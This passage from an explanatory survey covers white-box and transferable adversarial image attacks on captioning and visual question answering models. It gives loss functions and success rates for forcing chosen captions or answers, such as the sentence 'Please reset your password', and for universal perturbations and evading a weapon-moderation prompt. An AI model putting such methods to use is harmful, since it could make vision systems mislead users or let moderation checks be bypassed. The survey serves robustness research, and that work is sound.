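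The team then changed the output of individual attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the input. Some heads in Qwen2.5-VL promoted the image's answer and others promoted the caption's, regardless of which one the question asked about. A third group, which the team called router heads, promoted whichever source the question asked about. Multiplying the output of one router head by 10 improved accuracy on almost all the datasets, both for questions about images and for questions about captions.

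Researchers can also shift the preference without finding particular heads. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) compares a model's internal states under an instruction to use the image and an instruction to use the text. Adding the difference to the model's states as it generates an answer pushes the model toward one source or the other.

A model can fail to report what an image shows even when it has processed the image correctly. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana. These images conflict with what the models learned in training, not with a supplied text, so the study tests the language prior. At the final layer, the color in the picture scored higher than the usual color in 58% of cases for InternVL2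 and 96% for LLaVA-OneVision.

When the models failed, the picture's color had reached the language model, but the prior overrode it. Internal states differed between a blue and a yellow banana by about as much when the model answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue". Across seven models, the size of this difference correlated only weakly with success (0.20), while the gap between the two answers' scores at the final layer correlated strongly (0.85).

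To test which internal states determine the answer, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on the blue banana but replaced some of its states with those from a run on a yellow banana. Replacing only the states at the image positions changed the answer from the pictured color to the usual one in 51% to 84% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing only those at the text positions did so in at most 2%. So when the text was only a question, controlling the model's internal representation of the image was usually enough to control the answer. An attacker who can change only the image wants the same kind of control, but has to get it through small pixel changes. "Yellow" was also an easy target because the language prior already favored it.

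### Whether following text protects against image attacks

The texts in these conflict tests state an answer, while most prompts only ask for one. This difference matters for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which had the highest text preference on the photographs in Deng and colleagues' study. Adding an unrelated Wikipedia passage left its accuracy at 79.4%, practically the same as with no added text. The model followed text that contained an answer and otherwise relied on the image, so its strong preference for text would give it little protection against an attacked photograph if the only text were a question.

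Even when the text contains the answer, a model can be more likely to follow an attacked image than an unaltered one, because entropy measures only how certain the model is, and it can be certain of a wrong answer. In the example above, H_t was 0.2 and H_v was 0.6, which favored the text. Suppose an attacker optimizes the image until the model is almost certain of a wrong answer, lowering H_v to 0.05. ΔH then rises from −1 to +1.2, and the model should now tend to follow the image, according to the pattern that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found.

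An attack that only scrambles the image features could instead make the model less certain about the image and more likely to follow the text. Both predictions are extrapolations, since the team varied the difficulty of ordinary images and did not test adversarial ones.

Following the text also lowers accuracy when the text is false. On unaltered photographs, a true description raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy by about 13 points and a false one lowered it by about 51. If every description had one of these two effects, adding descriptions would improve average accuracy only if at least 80% were true. After fine-tuning, the gain was 10 points and the loss 6, so the threshold fell to about 38%. Attacks on the images would lower it further, because the model would be less accurate when relying on the image alone.

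*Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* (2022) attacked the images in 1,000 news posts and left the text unchanged. The accuracy of five fake-news detectors fell by up to 60%, whereas attacks on the text had minimal effect. This experiment does not show whether truthful text would have helped, because the text of a fake post may be false even when no attacker has changed it, and the detector's job is to judge it.

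Cui and colleagues came closer to directly testing truthful text against an adversarial image. They had LLaVA write a general one-sentence description of each object class, then added the correct object's description to the prompt and kept everything else the same. Accuracy on the attacked images rose by a large margin in all three models, though not to its level before the attack. True text can therefore offset part of the damage. But this was an encoder-only attack, so it was not designed to overcome the description.

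## White-box attacks on image captioning

A captioning model is given either a fixed prompt, such as "Describe the image", or no prompt at all, so it starts with no text evidence about the picture. However, it also takes in the words it has already written. After "A red stop", the next word is very likely to be "sign", even if the image features are unclear. These earlier words might therefore help keep a caption correct when an attacker has changed the image.

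The probability of a caption S with N words, given an image I with perturbation δ, is a product:

P(S | I + δ) = P(S₁ | I + δ) · P(S₂ | I + δ, S₁) · … · P(S_N | I + δ, S₁, …, S_{N−1})

Each word in the caption depends on the image and on all the words before it. The attacker cannot edit those earlier words directly, but they are not clean text, because the model generated them from the attacked image.

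### Forcing a chosen caption

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, tested whether an attacker could make a model output a caption chosen in advance. Their method, Show-and-Fool, attacked Show-and-Tell, a captioner that predates large language models. In Show-and-Tell, a convolutional network turns the picture into features, and a recurrent network writes the caption one word at a time, carrying a summary of the earlier words from step to step.

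At each position t, the model gives every word k in its vocabulary a score z_t(k). The attacker wants the target word S_t to have the highest score at its position, so Show-and-Fool minimizes this loss:

loss = Σ_t max{ −m, max_{k≠S_t} z_t(k) − z_t(S_t) }

The difference on the right is the highest score among the other words minus the target word's score, and m is a safety margin, which the team usually set to 1. In one of their examples, the attack changes the caption for a photograph of a stop sign to "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed." If "red" has the highest score at the second position, 7, and "brown" scores 4, this position adds 3 to the loss, and the gradient shows which pixel changes would narrow the gap. If "brown" later reaches 8.5 while "red" stays at 7, its lead of 1.5 exceeds the margin. The term then stays at −1 and has no gradient, so the optimizer works only on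 the words that are not yet far enough ahead.

Chen and colleagues computed the scores by giving the recurrent network the earlier words of the target caption. They scored "bear", for example, as if the model had already written "A brown teddy". If every target word scores highest under this assumption, a model that always picks the highest-scoring word will write the target caption. It writes "A", which becomes part of its next input, then "brown", and so on to the end of the sentence. The attacker has therefore already accounted for the text the model has written so far at each step.

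Show-and-Fool minimizes c · loss + ‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖ is the total length of the change to the image, rather than setting a fixed perturbation budget. The team searched for a value of c that made the attack succeed with little noise. They attacked 1,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, using target captions that the model had produced for other photographs chosen at random. The model output the exact target in 95.8% of cases. The average noise was equivalent to changing each brightness value by about half a level out of 255, assuming the standard input size for this encoder.

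In a second version of the attack, the caption only has to contain certain keywords, in any position. For each keyword, the loss uses the position where that word is closest to being the model's top choice. The attacker no longer knows the rest of the sentence, so the method starts with the original caption and replaces it with the model's current caption every five steps. Two keywords can also fit the same position, as in "A dog" and "A cat", so once one is the top choice there, the method excludes the other from that position. Success rates were 97.1%, 97.5% and 96.0% for one, two and three keywords. Given the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the attack made the model caption a picture of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee", with the model filling in the other words to fit the keywords.

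Chen and colleagues tested their altered images on a second captioner, Show-Attend-and-Tell, which uses the image features again for each word. They measured similarity with BLEU-4, which compares sequences of up to four words and equals 1 for identical captions. In the strongest setting, the second model's captions scored 0.245 against the attacker's targets and 0.066 against its own original captions. The two models' captions for unaltered photographs scored only 0.352 against each other, so 0.245 indicates substantial transfer. But the transfer required about ten times as much noise as the white-box attack, and both models used the same type of encoder, which probably helped the attack transfer.

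### Leaving some words to the model

In the keyword attack, the model could put the false words anywhere. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, set a harder task, in which the attacker fixes the words at certain positions and the model fills in the others. The target might be "a _ cat on a _". The attacker then has to raise the total probability of all captions that fit the pattern:

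P(fixed words | I + δ) = Σ P(fixed words, free words | I + δ)

The sum covers every way of filling the gaps, and there are far too many to compute, so the team kept only the three most likely words for each gap. With three gaps, that leaves 27 combinations. Their second method takes the single most likely way of filling the gaps and increases the resulting caption's lead over competing captions. Both methods work on the probability of the whole caption, whereas Show-and-Fool's loss treats each position separately.

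The table gives the success rates against Show-Attend-and-Tell, for 1,000 photographs with five target captions each.

| Words left free | Sum over ways of filling the gaps | Single most likely way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| 1 | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| 2 | 75.9% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 56.0% | 75.3% |

The running text does hinder the attacker here, because when the model chooses some of the words, the later fixed words have to follow text the attacker did not write. But a failed attack did not necessarily leave the caption correct. With three free words, the first method still put about 80% of the fixed words in the right places.

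Show-and-Tell was much harder to control, and the first method forced only 44.0% of complete captions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's recurrent network, which receives the image features only once, before the first word. The image therefore has less direct influence on later words, which were harder to force. This obstacle has largely disappeared in modern VLMs because their language models, like Show-Attend-and-Tell, can use the image features at every word.

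The 44.0% is also not directly comparable with Show-and-Fool's 95.8%, because Chen and colleagues adjusted the noise for each image. When Xu and colleagues ran both methods on the same version of Show-and-Tell, with one fixed setting for the trade-off between noise and success, Show-and-Fool succeeded in 65.9% of cases and the better of their methods in 71.3%.

### Attacks that ignore the language model

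Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues asked in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021) whether language context makes a model more resistant. An earlier result from Chen and colleagues suggested that it might. They had used two standard attacks on the image classifier inside Show-and-Tell. Both fooled the classifier every time, but the captions mentioned the false class, or a broader category containing it, in only 22.4% and 34.5% of cases.

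Aafaq and colleagues showed that much of this apparent resistance came from attacking the wrong layer. The recurrent network takes its input from a hidden layer, not from the classifier's final label. Without using the language model, the team trained a network to generate noise that made one photograph's hidden-layer features match another's. Show-and-Tell then gave both photographs exactly the same caption in 31.9% of cases at the lowest noise setting and 64.1% at the highest. For Show-Attend-and-Tell, the rates were 39.3% and 66.7%. When similar wording also counted as a success, the rates at the highest setting were 90.1% for Show-and-Tell and 95.3% for Show-Attend-and-Tell.

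The language model in these experiments wrote captions that fit the image features it received, and it had no other input that could have shown those features were false. Making its recurrent network four times as large did not help against the attacks.

More recent encoder-only attacks apply the same idea to VLMs. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) distorts the encoder's output and then asks the models to describe the image in one sentence. Its adversarial images also work on other tasks and on other VLMs with the same encoder. *VEAttack* changes the feature vectors of individual image patches instead of the single vector that summarizes the whole image. Neither attack has to be recomputed for each prompt, so the prompt is not an effective defense against them.

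### Captioners built on large language models

Captioners built on transformers and large language models have replaced the recurrent ones, so the success rates above are mainly of historical interest. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, tested whether attacks still succeed against a captioner with a much stronger language model. They attacked OpenFlamingo, which connects a CLIP encoder to a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 500 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

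They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how many phrases a caption shares with human-written captions of the same image and gives distinctive phrases more weight. The minimum is 0, and good captions can score above 100. The table also shows how often the attack made the model output one of two exact sentences, "Please reset your password" or "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination".

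| Perturbation budget | CIDEr, no example images | CIDEr, four clean examples | Short sentence forced | Long sentence forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 94.6 | – | – |
| 1/255 | 9.6 | 11.3 | 51.7% | 4.0% |
| 4/255 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 100% | 83.8% |

Human captions randomly assigned to the wrong photographs get a CIDEr score of about 3.0. OpenFlamingo's captions scored lower than that under the 4/255 attack.

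The third column tests clean text in the form of example captions. The model received four unaltered photographs with their true captions before the one it had to describe. These examples raised the score by more than 10 points on clean photographs but by less than 2 on attacked ones. They show the model what a caption should look like, but contain no information about the photograph it has to describe.

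Newer tests give similar results. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5 on 500 COCO photographs. The model's CIDEr score fell from 121.3 to 12.9 at 4/255 and to 6.3 at 8/255. These scores are higher than OpenFlamingo's, but the attack ran for only 100 steps, so LLaVA is not necessarily more robust. A stronger attack, which used several reference captions and retried the images that had resisted the first attempt, reduced the score to 1.6 at 8/255.

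Malik and colleagues also changed the prompt. In some versions they warned the model that the image might have been attacked, or that it definitely had been. In others they put random characters or sentences before the instruction. Under the stronger attack, these changes helped only marginally, if at all.

An attacker may not need to compute a new perturbation for each photograph. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks BLIP, a 2022 transformer captioner, with a single pattern that covers 7 of the 577 patches into which the model divides an image. Parekh optimized the pattern on 20 photographs, and on new ones it produced the chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time. However, the target captions were all simple phrases of the form "a picture of a balloon". The attack also doesn't limit how much the pixels inside the patches can change, so a person could notice the pattern.

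### How early errors spread

A fluent model chooses words that fit what it has already written, which can make an attacker's job easier. In an example from Schlarmann and Hein, an attack at 1/255 on a photograph of horses grazing in a field produced a caption about a giraffe in an enclosure trying to drink from a bucket. The attack had no target caption and only reduced the probability of the correct one. Once the model had written "giraffe", an enclosure became a more likely setting.

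Suppose the image still favors "field" over "enclosure" by 1 unit of log-odds, but the word "giraffe" favors "enclosure" by 2. If the two add up, the combined evidence favors "enclosure" by 1, even though the attack has not reversed the image evidence about the setting. Unlike the passages in Barua and colleagues' tests of the additive rule, this text comes from the attacked image, so it can repeat and extend the image's error.

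The words the model has already generated can also hinder the attacker. If the first important words are correct, they make a correct continuation more likely. The attacker therefore gains most by changing words at points where the caption could continue in several ways.

In *Few Tokens Matter*, He, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured the model's uncertainty at each word it generated and concentrated the attack on the most uncertain 20% or so. This changed the meaning of the output about as much as attacking every position. They first described these words as governing the course of the output, but in a revised version, *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (2025), they claim only that the words account for a disproportionate share of the attack's influence.

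Errors follow a similar pattern without an attacker. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) found that when models reason in writing about images, hallucinations (statements the image does not support) mostly begin at uncertain turning points in the reasoning.

Both findings fit the idea that a few early word choices determine much of the rest of the caption. But neither shows how much of the later error comes from the words already generated, because the image also influences every word. Researchers could test this directly by restoring the original image after the first wrong words and checking whether the caption recovers.

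### Damaging a caption and dictating one

The caption written so far hinders an attacker more when the goal is an exact sentence. To damage a caption, the attacker only needs to make the model write something false, and fluency then helps carry the error forward. An exact sentence requires the model to choose every target word in the right order, including words that would be unlikely in a normal caption. Schlarmann and Hein compared the two goals on 100 photographs at 1/255.

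| Attack steps | CIDEr after an untargeted attack | Exact sentence forced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

After 10 steps, the attack had already made the captions much worse, but it had not once forced the exact target sentence. Longer sentences also seem harder to force, since the attack succeeded much less often with the sentence about vaccination than with the one about passwords. The two also differ in subject, however, so length may not be the only reason.

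Attacks could make early captioning models write only a limited range of sentences. Chen and colleagues took their target captions from the model's own output because the model could produce only sentences similar to those in its training data. Xu and colleagues tested three models on two unfamiliar kinds of sentence. Only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced a passive sentence, and none of the models produced a relative clause.

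Large language models can write almost any sentence, so this restriction has mostly disappeared. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompted VLMs with "Please describe the image" and made them output the name of an academic conference instead. They tested four open models, including LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, on combinations of five prompts, ten images and ten target sentences. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on average, and at least 78% of the time for every pairing of model and prompt.

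Ordinary PGD had failed at this task on LLaVA. Wang and colleagues replaced its fixed steps with Adam, an optimizer that uses information from earlier gradients, and kept the pixels within the budget with a smooth function instead of a projection. Their attack succeeded on the same model with the same prompts, so PGD's failure was not evidence that the text protected the model. Malik and colleagues also reached success rates close to 100% on LLaVA-1.5 with a 10,000-step targeted attack, although they tested only 25 images with three target captions each.

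Better language models have also made untargeted attacks harder for a user to notice. In Xu and colleagues' two examples, an untargeted attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell produced ungrammatical captions, which could alert a user that something had gone wrong. OpenFlamingo's captions were sometimes obviously faulty too, and at 4/255 it repeated "spider web" over and over for one photograph. But at 1/255, most of the sample captions fluently described things not in the picture.

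## White-box attacks on visual question answering

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a user's question about an image, usually in a word or two. An attacked image can alter a caption as the model writes it, but it cannot change the user's question. The question also narrows the range of sensible answers, which might make it harder for an attacker to force a wrong one.

The attacker's task depends on whether they know the question in advance. Someone who uploads images to a moderation system may be able to guess the operator's standard prompt, but someone who posts a photograph online does not know what viewers will ask a model about it.

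### When the attacker knows the question

In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) attacked two of the best VQA models of the time. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA challenge, uses the same network for every question. N2NMN assembles a different network for each question from smaller modules, and the team wanted to know whether this made it harder to fool. Both models choose from a fixed list of common answers, typically about 3,000 for models of this kind.

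The attacker takes an image x and a question Q, picks a wrong target answer y_t, and searches for an altered image x* that minimizes:

L(x*, Q, y_t) + λ₁ · [τ − L(x*, Q, y_p)] + λ₂ · max(0, d(x*, x) − B + κ)

Here L is low when the model gives an answer a high probability, and y_p is the model's current answer.

- **The first term** raises the probability of the target answer.
- **The second term** lowers the probability of the model's current answer, and drops out once that answer is the target. The constant τ keeps the term from becoming negative.
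- **The third term** limits the change to the image. The distance d is the root-mean-square change in brightness, with B = 20 levels, κ = 2 and λ₂ = 10. The penalty is therefore 0 up to a distance of 18 and rises to 20 at a distance of 20.

This limit is looser than a perturbation budget of 8/255, under which the root-mean-square change cannot exceed 8 levels. In practice, the average change was below 10 levels. The question appears in both loss terms, so the search adapts the image to it.

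| Target answers | Combinations of image, question and target | Success on MCB | Success on N2NMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong, chosen by hand | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Taken from the VQA dataset with their questions | 30,000 | 94.7–95.2% | 94.3–96.2% |
| Taken from a different type of question | 500 | 7.8% | 4.6% |

Both models had answered all the questions in the first row correctly before the attack. Afterwards, they almost always gave the incorrect target answer a probability above 0.7. The ranges in the second row cover five images, each combined with the same 6,000 question-answer pairs. The true success rates may be slightly higher, because the team counted "left" as a failure when the target was "to left".

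The attack also changed which parts of the image the models used. Both models compute an attention map, which weights regions of the image by their relevance to the question. In one photograph, the maps originally focused on a stop sign. After the attack, they focused on a street sign, and the models identified a one-way sign. The question was supposed to direct the models to the right region, but the attacker could redirect them by changing the pixels.

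Xu and colleagues also attacked DenseCap, which locates objects in an image and writes a short caption for each region. At least one of its top five captions closely resembled the attacker's target in 97.2% of cases in one large test and 99.7% in another. DenseCap often still located the objects correctly. In one image, it found the plates but labeled them all "a window on a building".

### What the question rules out

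The low success rates in the last row of the table come from the language prior, which is what the models had learned about which answers go with which questions. Each question was one of five types, such as "What color" and "How many", and its target answer belonged to another type, so the attack had to overcome this prior to succeed.

The additive rule from Barua and colleagues' work illustrates the difference. Suppose that, from the question "What animal is next to the man?" alone, a model gives "dog" a probability of 20%, "horse" 10% and "partly" 0.0001%. The log-odds of "dog" over "horse" are only 0.7, so a small amount of false image evidence is enough to change the answer from "dog" to "horse". To change it to "partly", the attacker has to overcome log-odds of 12.2.

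Whether an attack succeeded depended far more on the question and target answer than on the image. In a test with 5,000 images and ten question-answer pairs, attacks using nine of the pairs succeeded on every image, while those using the tenth always failed. For N2NMN, the failing pair was the question "Who manufactured this plane?" with the target answer "japan".

The models also answered "What sport is this?" for 5,000 ordinary images. Starting from a single image, the attack could force every answer that a model had given at least once. N2NMN gave fewer different answers than MCB, so the attacker had fewer possible targets.

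However, an attack that fails to produce a nonsensical target answer can still make the model lose the correct one. When the attack tried to make MCB answer "partly" to the question about the animal, it failed, but MCB's top answer became "yes", with a probability of 4.2%. The next four were "middle", "on wall", "left" and "background", so none of the top five was even the right type of answer to the question.

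Attackers also have little reason to want an answer that doesn't fit the question. If a moderation system prompts the model with "Does this image show a weapon?", someone hiding a weapon wants the answer "no", which the language prior doesn't rule out.

### One image for many questions

An image optimized for one question may fail on another. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) optimized images to make OpenFlamingo answer "unknown" to a single prompt. When they asked other questions about the same images, the model gave that answer only 39% of the time. Optimizing on ten prompts raised this to 86%, but adding more prompts made little difference.

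Their method, CroPA, makes the prompts harder to overcome during the optimization:

minimize over δ, maximize over η: L(f(x + δ, t + η), T)

The perturbation δ changes the image x by at most 16/255, and η changes the vectors that represent the words of the prompt t. L is the model's loss for the target text T, so δ makes the target more likely while η makes it less likely.

At each step, CroPA picks one of the ten prompts and adjusts the image to lower the loss. Every few steps, it also adjusts the current prompt's vectors to raise the loss. The image therefore has to work against prompts altered to make the target output as unlikely as possible. The attacker discards the changes to the prompts at the end and tests the image with ordinary prompts, so CroPA is still an image-only attack.

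The table shows how often OpenFlamingo gave exactly the target answer to questions about the content of the image.

| Target answer | One prompt | Ten prompts | CroPA, ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unknown" | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| "not sure" | 36% | 55% | 86% |
| "very good" | 52% | 93% | 97% |
| "metaphor" | 56% | 92% | 99% |

"Unknown" could be a reasonable answer to almost any question, but "metaphor" fits hardly any, so the restriction that Xu and colleagues found in 2017 seems to have largely disappeared in models that write free text. Differences in attack strength probably don't fully explain this, since the earlier attack could change the image more and run for up to 1,000 steps. A more likely reason is that the older models learned to choose from a fixed set of answers by question type, whereas a language model can write any word. No one has run both attacks on the same models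 to check this.

An untargeted version of CroPA only needed to change the model's answer. With ten prompts, it changed 77% of the answers to image-specific questions, a smaller share than the targeted version forced to "unknown" on OpenFlamingo. This suggests that many answers survived the untargeted attack because its optimization was weaker, not because the question protected them.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*, noticed that CroPA's images often kept some of their original meaning. In one example, the target was "poison", and BLIP-2 answered "the horse is eating the poison" when given a picture that contained a horse.

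Their attack, CIA, tries to replace the original content at every stage of the model's processing. A language model predicts a next word at every position in its input, including the positions occupied by the image and the question. CIA uses all of these predictions:

loss = 0.36 · L_image + 0.24 · L_text + 0.40 · L_output

If the target is "dog", the first term makes "dog" a likely prediction at the image positions. The second makes a false description, such as "This image shows a dog", likely at the text positions, and the third makes "dog" likely in the answer. The user's words stay the same, but the image changes what the model predicts while processing them. The extended bound from Yang, Wei and colleagues includes this kind of interaction, in which an attack on the image can weaken the text's contribution.

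Across 21 target words, CIA succeeded on 71.9% of question prompts for BLIP-2, compared with 47.8% for CroPA. Using only the image positions or only the text positions succeeded about 31% of the time, so the attack needed both. When the prompt asked the model to classify the image, for example by naming its main theme in one word, CIA could still make it answer "no" in 97.6% of cases, which is further evidence that the type of question no longer restricts the attacker much.

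### Why random questions are enough

CroPA and CIA force a model to give a chosen answer, whereas *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is designed to make it answer incorrectly on as many questions as possible, without the attacker knowing the questions in advance. Its main target is InstructBLIP, whose Q-Former uses the question to select which image features reach the language model. If clean text could steer a model toward undamaged image information, it should have a good chance of doing so in this design.

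The team took 32 images from VQA v2, a standard dataset of questions about everyday photographs, with 50 questions for each. They ran PGD for 20 steps with a budget of 8/255. They compared an attacker who knew all 50 test questions with one who drew questions for the attack at random from the whole dataset, so most were unrelated to the image.

They also compared two loss functions. The end-to-end loss pushes the language model away from its original answers. The QAVA loss stops at the Q-Former's output, a grid of 32 by 768 numbers, and maximizes the average squared change:

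L_QAVA = (1/MN) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ − q′ᵢⱼ)²

Here q is the output for the original image and q′ is the output for the attacked image, both with the same question. M and N are the dimensions of the grid. The attack doesn't need the correct answer or the language model.

The table gives the scores of InstructBLIP with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna language model. "Other" covers open questions that do not ask for a number or a yes or no.

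| Loss | Questions used in the attack | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 78.0 | 94.3 | 69.7 | 67.0 |
| End-to-end | 50 test questions | 42.4 | 71.1 | 50.6 | 17.6 |
| End-to-end | 25 random questions | 54.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 33.7 |
| QAVA | 50 test questions | 44.4 | 73.8 | 44.0 | 21.1 |
| QAVA | 1 random question | 45.7 | 75.6 | 46.3 | 21.7 |
| QAVA | 25 random questions | 44.1 | 73.3 | 46.6 | 20.2 |

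With the end-to-end loss, the attack was about 12 points weaker when the attacker didn't know the questions. When the attack targeted the Q-Former instead, using a single random question did nearly as much damage as knowing all 50, so the 12-point gap doesn't show that the text protects the model.

With ten random questions, the QAVA attack took 387 seconds and 6.3 GB of memory, compared with 7,788 seconds and 32.6 GB for the end-to-end attack on all 50 questions. An end-to-end attack on just one of the 50 questions took 208 seconds but left the overall score at 57.1.

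Zhang and colleagues say they cannot explain why unrelated questions work. Such questions may work because the model's Q-Former selects from the same encoder output for every question, so a different question will mostly retrieve different parts of the same damaged information.

The end-to-end loss is a less useful guide for the attacker when a question is unrelated to the image. A model asked about a bus in a picture of a kitchen may answer "no" even if most of the image features change. An attack that changes that answer may not necessarily damage the features needed to answer a question about the kitchen.

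Several of the team's other results fit this explanation. Replacing the random questions with ones that a model had written for each image strengthened the attack only slightly, lowering the overall score from 44.9 to 43.3. The attack also harmed captioning, which involves no question. With ten random questions, the QAVA attack reduced InstructBLIP's CIDEr score from 160.5 to 16.9, while the end-to-end attack reduced it only to 71.4.

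The QAVA loss was consistently the better choice on the four versions of InstructBLIP. On two of the four versions of BLIP-2, however, an end-to-end attack with 25 random questions did more damage than QAVA with ten.

An attacker can still make an image's effect depend on the wording of the question. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed images to protect people's privacy by making VLMs refuse harmful questions about them while still answering legitimate ones. Their method, ProAda, blocked over 90% of harmful questions and allowed over 90% of legitimate ones. Correct answers to some questions about an attacked image are therefore no evidence that the model will answer others correctly.

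### Scores by question type

The yes/no scores in the QAVA table make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing on a balanced set of such questions already scores about 50%. InstructBLIP fell from 94.3 to 73.3 under the QAVA attack with 25 random questions, which removed 47% of its margin over chance. On open questions, where guessing scores close to 0, the same attack removed 70% of its score.

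Some of the remaining margin may also come from the language prior. Most photographs do not show rain, so "no" is a good guess for "Is it raining?" even if the image features are useless. Number questions also have common answers, such as 1 or 2. Zhang and colleagues did not measure text-only accuracy, so their results cannot show how much image evidence survived the attack.

The type of question does not guarantee a minimum score either. The team repeated the experiment on a version of InstructBLIP that uses a different language model, FlanT5-XL. PGD with the QAVA loss and ten random questions reduced the model's score on yes/no questions from 91.3 to 55.4, close to chance.

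The Carlini-Wagner attack, which balances damage against the total size of the perturbation instead of limiting the change to each pixel, reduced the yes/no score to 18.4, far below chance. The attacked image therefore did more harm than removing the image evidence would have done, since a model guessing "yes" or "no" without that evidence would have scored much higher. The attacked model must often have given some other reply or systematically chosen the wrong answer.

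### One perturbation for many images

All the attacks described so far compute a separate perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker can add to any image. In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) optimized such patterns on 200,000 photographs without using questions or a language model.

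Most encoder-only attacks distort the encoder's final output. The team instead looked for the most vulnerable part inside the encoder, where attention layers pass information between patches of the image. They found the best targets were the value vectors in the middle layers, which hold the content each patch contributes to the others. The rest of the attention mechanism determines how much of that content each patch receives.

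The table shows scores before and after the attack, at a budget of 16/255. ScienceQA contains multiple-choice science questions, and POPE contains questions about whether a named object is in the picture.

| Model | VQA v2 | ScienceQA | POPE, random objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 80.0 → 0.3 | 73.4 → 0.7 | 88.1 → 51.6 |
| LLaVA | 56.6 → 2.1 | 59.5 → 1.7 | 66.3 → 52.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 75.6 → 46.8 | 54.3 → 44.6 | 88.1 → 69.5 |
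| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.8 → 42.8 | 76.0 → 66.3 | 84.4 → 55.6 |

The two LLaVA models use the same encoder, and the same pattern disabled both. LLaVA-1.5's 0.7% on multiple-choice questions is far below what guessing would achieve, so the attack seems to have stopped it from giving usable answers. Its POPE score of about 50% may be higher only because of how the test is scored. If the test counts every reply without a "no" as "yes", a model that writes gibberish will be marked right half the time.

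Qwen2.5-VL lost 36 points on VQA v2 but only about 10 on ScienceQA. General knowledge and the list of options can help with a science question, so the text may have provided useful evidence on ScienceQA. Confirming this would require text-only scores on the same questions.

LLaVA-1.5's apparent robustness depended almost entirely on the attacker's objective. With the same budget, a universal perturbation that targeted the encoder's final output reduced the model's VQA v2 score only from 80.0 to 72.1.

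Forcing a particular answer with a reusable pattern is much harder than just changing the answer. When Luo and colleagues tested CroPA's perturbations on new images and new prompts together, success rates were close to 0, although they had not designed the method for this. *VisInject* encoded a target phrase in a universal image, converted that image into noise, and added the noise to ordinary photographs and screenshots at 16/255. Across 6,615 pairs of replies from four open models, the reply changed in 66.4% but contained anything related to the target in only 0.756%.

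BLIP-2's replies did not change in any of its 2,205 test pairs. CroPA forced the answer "unknown" on the same family of models in 86% of cases with the same budget, so this result does not show that BLIP-2 is immune. The conversion into noise may have removed the part of the signal that BLIP-2 responds to.

### Newer models and longer texts

Tests on more recent models give mixed results, and the attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) used a two-stage attack at 16/255 to try to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer "A coconut." for each of 200 everyday photographs. The first stage, which attacks the vision encoder without any text, failed to move the image features close enough to the target for 153 photographs. For the other 47, the word "coconut" appeared in the model's output 38 times. Most failures therefore occurred at the encoder, before any text was involved.

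*Mind the Spike* (2026) tested models including Qwen3-VL with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. Accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 73.9% to 70.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and did not fall for the 32-billion-parameter version. The attack targeted unusually large activations inside the models, not their answers. It succeeded in affecting these activations in at least 90% of attempts on most models, so the small loss of accuracy shows that they matter little for the answers. The result doesn't show how much accuracy the models would lose if an attack targeted the answers themselves.

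The text in these experiments was nearly always a short question or instruction. None of the experiments tested a long document describing the image or a conversation with many turns. Longer text could help because it may contain evidence about the answer and makes it harder for the attacker to anticipate the full input. Luo and colleagues came closest to testing this when they placed two extra example images before the question, which they had not done when optimizing the attack. CroPA's success rate on image-specific questions fell only from 98% to 96%, but the examples contained no information about the attacked image.

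A conversation could also make the attack more harmful. If the attack causes a wrong answer to the first question, that answer becomes part of the text for the second, just as a wrong word in a caption influences the words after it. An experiment could separate these effects by giving the model the same attacked image with a true conversation history, a history of its own wrong answers, or no history.

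## Retrieval and matching: attacking the image, the text or both

The attacks on question answering changed only the image, so they don't directly measure how much the clean text limited the attacker. Studies of image search and matching come closer because they compare an image-only attack with a joint attack, which changes both the image and the text, on the same model and task. If the joint attack succeeds much more often, keeping the text clean prevents many failures.

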